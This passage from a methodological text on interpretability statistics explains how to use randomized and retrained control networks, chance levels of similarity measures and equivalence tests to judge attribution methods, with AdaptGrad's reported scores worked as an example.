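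## Using control networks to judge whether a deviation is abnormal

A method's check score may differ from the raw gradient's because the method is flawed or because of the particular networks or images in the experiment. Zhou and colleagues called AdaptGrad's scores normal without a way to separate these causes. Researchers can separate them using control pairs, which are pairs of maps they compare only to learn how much similarity to expect from chance, from the input or from retraining.

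### Four comparisons on a weather model

Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, used control pairs to check explanations of a weather-forecasting neural network. The network receives two past states of the atmosphere, with 166 fields such as the temperature at a given height, and predicts the state six hours later. An attribution map shows how much each field at each grid point contributed to one forecast value, such as the rainfall at one place during Hurricane Laura in 2020.

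They replaced all the network's weights with random values, using five different seeds, and computed maps for the trained network and the five random ones. They then made four comparisons:

| Comparison | What a high similarity would mean |
|---|---|
| Trained network's map with random networks' maps | The map depends little on what the network learned |
| Random networks' maps with each other | The architecture, the input and the method make maps alike without any learning |
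| Trained network's map with the input | The map is largely a copy of the input |
| Random networks' maps with the input | The method copies the input even when the network has learned nothing |

For the hurricane forecasts of temperature and rainfall, the integrated gradients maps of a trained and a random network were less similar than those of two random networks. Training therefore changed the map more than a new random seed does. The result also held for 50 forecasts chosen at random and for 50 with very large errors. Gradient times input did about as well.

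The maps had almost no spatial resemblance to the input. But when Lucatelli and colleagues ranked the fields by total attribution, the ranking partly matched a ranking by size, which could mean that the method simply gives large fields more attribution. To test this, they removed one field at a time and measured how much the forecast changed. Integrated gradients predicted these changes better than field size did.

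They compared maps by Pearson correlation, which keeps the signs, instead of rank correlation. Most of a map's millions of entries are close to zero, and these would inflate a rank correlation, as the black background does on MNIST.

Pearson correlation has the opposite weakness, because a few large entries can dominate it. This network has a skip connection that copies the current value of the forecast variable at the target straight to the output, so even a random network gives credit to that entry. Suppose the entry has the value $a$ in both maps, and the other $n$ entries are unrelated, with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The correlation is then about

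$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+ns^2},$$

or 0.5 if the shared entry supplies half of the map's total squared attribution. A similarity of 0.5 between a trained and a random network would look like a failure, but two random networks would show it too.

The comparison with random networks is still easy to pass. Guided backpropagation would probably pass it, because its maps for random networks approximate the input image, while its map for a trained network is a filtered copy of that image. Two random networks would therefore give more similar maps than a trained network and a random one. Comparing the random networks' maps with the input image would show the copying.

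### Counting networks as well as images

Each pool of 50 forecasts comes from one trained network and the same five random ones. Lucatelli and colleagues paired the scores for each forecast to test whether their differences were significant. This test shows whether the result would hold for other forecasts by the same networks, but not whether it would hold for other networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a test that counts networks. Its title refers to researchers who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner in 2009, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain activity because they had not corrected for testing many places at once. The test computes some statistic $T$ for the trained network and for $B$ randomized ones. The p-value is

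$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks with }T\ge T_{\text{trained}}}{B+1}.$$

With five random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or 0.17, however many images the researchers use. They need 19 random networks to reach 0.05.

The choice of comparison can reverse a conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained small classifiers, called probes, to distinguish positive from negative film reviews using the internal activations of the language model BERT. Probes on every layer did far better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 randomly initialized copies of BERT. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly outperformed those on the random copies. Much of the information was already present in the words and survived random layers.

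For attribution methods, the paper suggests that $T$ could be the correlation between a map's scores and the actual effects of changing the input. This choice would penalize accurate methods. In a linear model $w^{\top}x$, the raw gradient exactly predicts the effect of raising each feature by one, whether $w$ is trained or random. The correlation is therefore 1 in every network, and the p-value is 1, the worst possible result, even though the method is perfectly accurate. A better statistic for the consistency check is one minus the average similarity between a network's map and the maps of all the other networks. It is high for the trained network if its map differs from the random networks' maps.

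A single random network is sometimes enough. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), which switches off parts of language models, repeated a random control with eight more seeds. The results varied by about one percentage point in total for one model, but depended mainly on the seed for another. The paper recommends using at least five seeds when a control shows a large effect or an effect in an unexpected direction.

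Random networks are an imperfect comparison, however many are used. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of brain activity, calls its random-weight models "a matched reference, not a permutation null". In a permutation test, the real and shuffled data would be interchangeable if there were no effect, but a trained network can differ from a random one in ways that have little to do with what it learned, such as the size of its weights.

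### Maps that fade instead of changing

The size of the weights matters in the *GeoXplain* experiment by Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026). They explained forecasts by Aurora, a large weather model, for three regions and randomized the whole model with five seeds, which gave 15 runs per method. They measured the correlation between maps and each map's spatial energy, which is near zero if the map is almost constant.

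| Method | Maps that collapsed | Correlation with the original map | Energy relative to the original map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 10 of 15 | 0.009 | 0.0007 |
| Integrated gradients | 15 of 15 | None reported | 0.00006 |

Unlike correlation, energy is defined even for a constant map. It also keeps the overall size of the attributions, which Adebayo and colleagues removed by scaling.

An attribution map can lose almost all its energy without changing its pattern. Halving every weight in a ten-layer ReLU network without biases shrinks all class scores and input gradients by a factor of $2^{10}=1024$. If energy is the sum of squared entries, it falls to about a millionth of its original value, while the predicted class and the ranking of the pixels stay the same. Guided backpropagation's map would also shrink by a factor of 1024.

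The collapse in Aurora therefore shows that the randomized model hardly responds to its input, and an accurate map should reflect that. It does not show that the method would give a different pattern for a random model with normal-sized responses. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer, instead of drawing new ones, would at least keep the weights the same size. Researchers can then compare the patterns of the rescaled maps and report energy separately. Koprolin and colleagues treat their results as preliminary evidence that the software works, not as proof that the explanations are scientifically valid.

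### Each similarity measure has its own chance level

*qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) reports a case where two measures contradict each other. qZACH-ViT is a small transformer for medical images that divides an image into 196 patches and produces its own map of the evidence in each patch. Angelakis randomized all the weights and compared the maps from before and after for 28 images, four from each of seven datasets.

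| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 10% of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| GradCAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| RISE, which hides random parts of the image | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

The built-in map barely changed by cosine similarity, but its top patches changed almost completely, given that two unrelated rankings share about 10% of their top patches by chance.

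The high cosine comes from the form of the map. All its entries are positive, so even two unrelated maps point in roughly the same direction. If both maps have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and the correlation between them is $r$, their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{m^2+r s^2}{m^2+s^2}.$$

With $r=0$ and entries that vary by 20% around their mean, the cosine is $1/1.04=0.96$, which is the chance level for such maps.

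Angelakis concludes that, on all the measures, integrated gradients is the method most clearly sensitive to the weights. The table supports this only for cosine similarity. The overlap for integrated gradients is more than twice the chance level and higher than for the other three methods shown. If the top patches were chosen at random, the average overlap over 28 images would have a standard error of about 0.012, so an overlap of 0.109 is compatible with chance but 0.225 is not. The real standard error is larger because neighbouring patches tend to have similar scores.

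The built-in map's rank correlation of −0.163 is also further from zero than expected from 28 pairs of unrelated maps. Comparing random networks with each other would show whether two random networks also produce partly opposite maps, but the experiment only compares trained networks with random ones.

The same gap makes a result in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) hard to interpret. After randomization, its maps of 100 ImageNet images had a Pearson correlation of 0.278 with the originals, a cosine similarity of 0.357 and an overlap (shared pixels divided by pixels selected in either map) of 0.042. Whether that overlap is high or low depends on how many pixels the maps select. Two random selections that each cover 8% of an image would have an overlap of $0.0064/0.1536=0.042$, but two that each cover 2% would have an overlap of only 0.010.

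Measures of similarity between networks' internal activations have the same problem. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) mismatched the images in each comparison, which should destroy any real similarity. Only three of eight measures fell to zero, and Bures similarity stayed between 0.26 and 0.29. The safest way to find the chance level is to compute every measure on pairs of random networks, using the same images and method.

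### Retrained networks as controls for invariance

An invariance check compares two networks that are supposed to be equivalent, so random networks are the wrong control. If researchers cancel a shift exactly in the first layer, they need no control for retraining. If they train a second network on the shifted data, as Zhou and colleagues probably did, the maps can differ because of the shift or because of the new training run. Researchers can measure how much the training run contributes by comparing the maps of two networks trained separately on the unshifted data.

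The control should copy the original comparison as closely as possible. If the networks for the shifted and unshifted data started from different random weights, the control networks should too. If they shared their starting weights, the control networks should share theirs and differ only in the order of the training images.

These invented scores show why the control matters:

| | Raw gradient | New method |
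|---|---|---|
| Two networks trained on the original data | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| One network trained on the original data, one on shifted data | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Loss due to the shift | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The new method has a higher invariance score than the raw gradient, 0.40 against 0.35, because it makes all networks' maps more alike. But the shift lowers its similarity by 0.06, six times as much as it lowers the raw gradient's.

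Each attribution method needs its own control, because how much further training changes a map depends on both the network and the method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared maps of chest X-rays from an early and a late stage in the training of three networks, using only the 2,430 images that all three classified correctly at both stages. With LayerCAM, the highlighted areas overlapped by 0.78 for InceptionV3 and 0.70 for DenseNet201. With GradCAM++, the order reversed, to 0.64 and 0.69. For ResNet50V2, the overlap was 0.52 with one method and 0.38 with the other. Further training therefore changes maps considerably even when the predictions stay correct, and training from scratch would probably change them more.

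### A procedure for comparing a method with the raw gradient

With these controls, researchers can decide whether a new method's deviation is abnormal as follows:

1. Before computing any scores, write down the similarity measures, the treatment of signs, the direction that would count against the method, and the largest gap that would not matter in practice. This gap is the margin $\Delta$.
2. Train several networks with different seeds, and make several randomized copies of each for the consistency check. For the invariance check, cancel the shift exactly or add retrained controls.
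3. Compute maps with the raw gradient, SmoothGrad and the new method for the same images. Use the same noise width and number of samples for both smoothing methods where possible.
4. For image $i$ and network pair $j$, subtract the raw gradient's score from the new method's score:
$$d_{ij}=s^{\text{new}}_{ij}-s^{\text{raw}}_{ij}.$$
5. Draw a random sample of the trained networks, with replacement, then of their randomized copies and of the images, and average the differences. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 90% of the averages is an interval for the true gap.
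6. Call the deviation abnormal if the whole interval lies beyond the margin, and call the methods equivalent if it lies entirely within the margin. Otherwise the result is undecided.
7. Repeat the calculation for each measure and for the gap from SmoothGrad.

Pairing removes much of the variation between images. An image with a large black background may give both methods a high score, but this effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Pairing also prevents misleading comparisons between groups that differ in other ways. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which studies the parts of a network credited with a behaviour, gives an example. Across findings of all sizes, real findings changed between analyses more often than random ones (73% of the time against 68%). When the paper compared only findings of the same size, the real ones changed less often (27% against 42%).

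The direction of the gap in step 1 can be hard to interpret, because noise and negative correlations can also lower a consistency score. A gap in either direction is therefore a good reason to look further. If a method scores lower than the raw gradient on both checks, noise may be the cause.

The resampling in step 5 must include networks because images from one network share that network's peculiarities. With only a handful of trained networks, resampling tends to give intervals that are too narrow, so it is safer to average the differences within each network and calculate a t-interval from those averages. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) takes this approach for ten language models. It averages over seeds within each model and tests whether the mean difference between two kinds of probe lies within ±0.03. That margin is twice a tolerance of 0.015 that came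 from the paper's own measurements.

The procedure should include methods with known defects, to test whether it can detect abnormal deviations. The edge detector should fail the consistency check, and a method that returns fresh random numbers should fail the invariance check. If either passes, the experiment cannot show that a new method is free of that defect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) makes this argument for research on language models. It removed directions that should have mattered to a model's predictions and recorded how often its test detected the removal. The detection rates in four settings were 100%, 79%, 55% and 7%. In the 7% setting, the removal had usually failed to have the intended effect, so it is also necessary to check that the known defect is present.

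### Finding no difference does not show equivalence

The null hypothesis of an ordinary significance test is that there is no difference. A small or noisy experiment rarely provides enough evidence to reject it, so treating a non-significant result as agreement would make almost any two methods appear alike.

Suppose researchers compare two methods on ten MNIST images and the difference has a standard error of 0.016. If the true gap is 0.03, a test at the usual 5% level will miss it about half the time. A gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, here 0.045, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. One experiment in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) could detect only changes of 0.081 or more, three times the size of an effect known to exist.

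An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The standard version uses two one-sided tests. If $\mu$ is the true average gap, the tests try to reject

$$H_1:\ \mu\le-\Delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad H_2:\ \mu\ge\Delta.$$

If the data reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, we conclude that the gap is smaller than the margin in either direction. This happens exactly when the 90% interval for the gap lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. Noise widens the interval, so noise alone can no longer make an experiment show equivalence.

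Two methods can be equivalent and still differ detectably. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared two systems on a five-point rating scale with an equivalence margin of 0.25. The interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229. Since the interval excludes zero, there was probably a small difference, but it was too small to matter by the test's margin.

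The conclusion depends on how well the margin is chosen. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) fixed its margin at five percentage points and also reported results for three and seven, so that readers could see how much the choice mattered. If researchers instead take the smallest margin that their data satisfy, any experiment will show equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) therefore describes margins of this kind as exclusion bounds, which rule out larger effects but do not show that smaller ones are negligible. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops tests for margins that depend on the data, using a continuous measure of evidence called an e-value.

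### AdaptGrad's published gaps as an example

*AdaptGrad* reports only average scores, without error bars or the number of images, so this calculation can only be rough. The figures below use the scores from the paper's first version and assume 1,000 images, the number used in the same group's older comparison.

For two unrelated maps with $d$ independent pixels, the rank correlation has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{d-1}$. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the standard error is 0.036 for one image and $0.036/\sqrt{1000}=0.0011$ for the average over 1,000 images. If the two methods' scores vary independently, their difference has a standard error of $0.0011\times\sqrt2=0.0016$. The 90% interval then extends 1.645 standard errors, or 0.0026, on either side of the difference.

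Neighbouring pixels usually have similar attributions, so the pixels are not independent. If the 784 pixels contain only as much information as 50 independent ones, the standard error of the difference rises to 0.0064 and the interval extends 0.0105 on either side.

| Gap from the raw gradient | Estimate | 90% interval, 784 independent pixels | 90% interval, equivalent of 50 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
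| AdaptGrad, consistency | −0.0006 | −0.0032 to 0.0020 | −0.0111 to 0.0099 |
| AdaptGrad, invariance | −0.0003 | −0.0029 to 0.0023 | −0.0108 to 0.0102 |
| SmoothGrad, consistency | −0.0020 | −0.0046 to 0.0006 | −0.0125 to 0.0085 |
| SmoothGrad, invariance | 0.0142 | 0.0116 to 0.0168 | 0.0037 to 0.0247 |

With a margin of 0.02, AdaptGrad is equivalent to the raw gradient on both checks under either assumption. SmoothGrad is equivalent on consistency, but its invariance result is undecided if the pixels are correlated. With a margin of 0.01, SmoothGrad's invariance gap is abnormal in the third column and undecided in the fourth. AdaptGrad narrowly misses equivalence in the fourth column. These margins only illustrate the arithmetic, since nobody fixed them before the experiment.

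The intervals could be too wide because AdaptGrad's maps are probably close to the raw gradient's, so the two scores should be correlated across images. Paired differences would then vary less than the calculation assumes, but computing them requires the scores for each image.

Zhou and colleagues' table also includes some results that nearly repeat the experiment. NoiseGrad, which perturbs the weights, scored the same as the raw gradient to four decimal places on both checks, so adding it to another method should change little. Adding it to AdaptGrad raised the invariance score from 0.3480 to 0.3485, and adding it to SmoothGrad lowered the score from 0.3625 to 0.3615. Both changes are larger than the 0.0003 gap between AdaptGrad and the raw gradient.

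The table of intervals omits the largest source of uncertainty, the peculiarities of the trained network. Every image shares that network, so using more images cannot average them out. The group's two experiments give an idea of their size. With a noise width of 0.2 in both, SmoothGrad's consistency gap was −0.0020 in one experiment and 0.0035 in the other, and its invariance gap was 0.014 in one and 0.057 in the other. The invariance gaps differ by 0.043, about 27 times the ideal standard error of 0.0016, though details other than the network may also have differed.

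AdaptGrad's invariance gap should vary less, because the method adds less noise on MNIST. Suppose the gap's standard deviation between trained networks is 0.01. Even with unlimited images, the 90% interval from one network would run from about −0.017 to 0.016, which is within a margin of 0.02 but not 0.01. Researchers also cannot estimate the standard deviation from a single network. They could with five separately trained networks, and if the estimate were 0.01, the interval would extend 0.0095 on either side of the gap, just narrow enough to show equivalence within 0.01.
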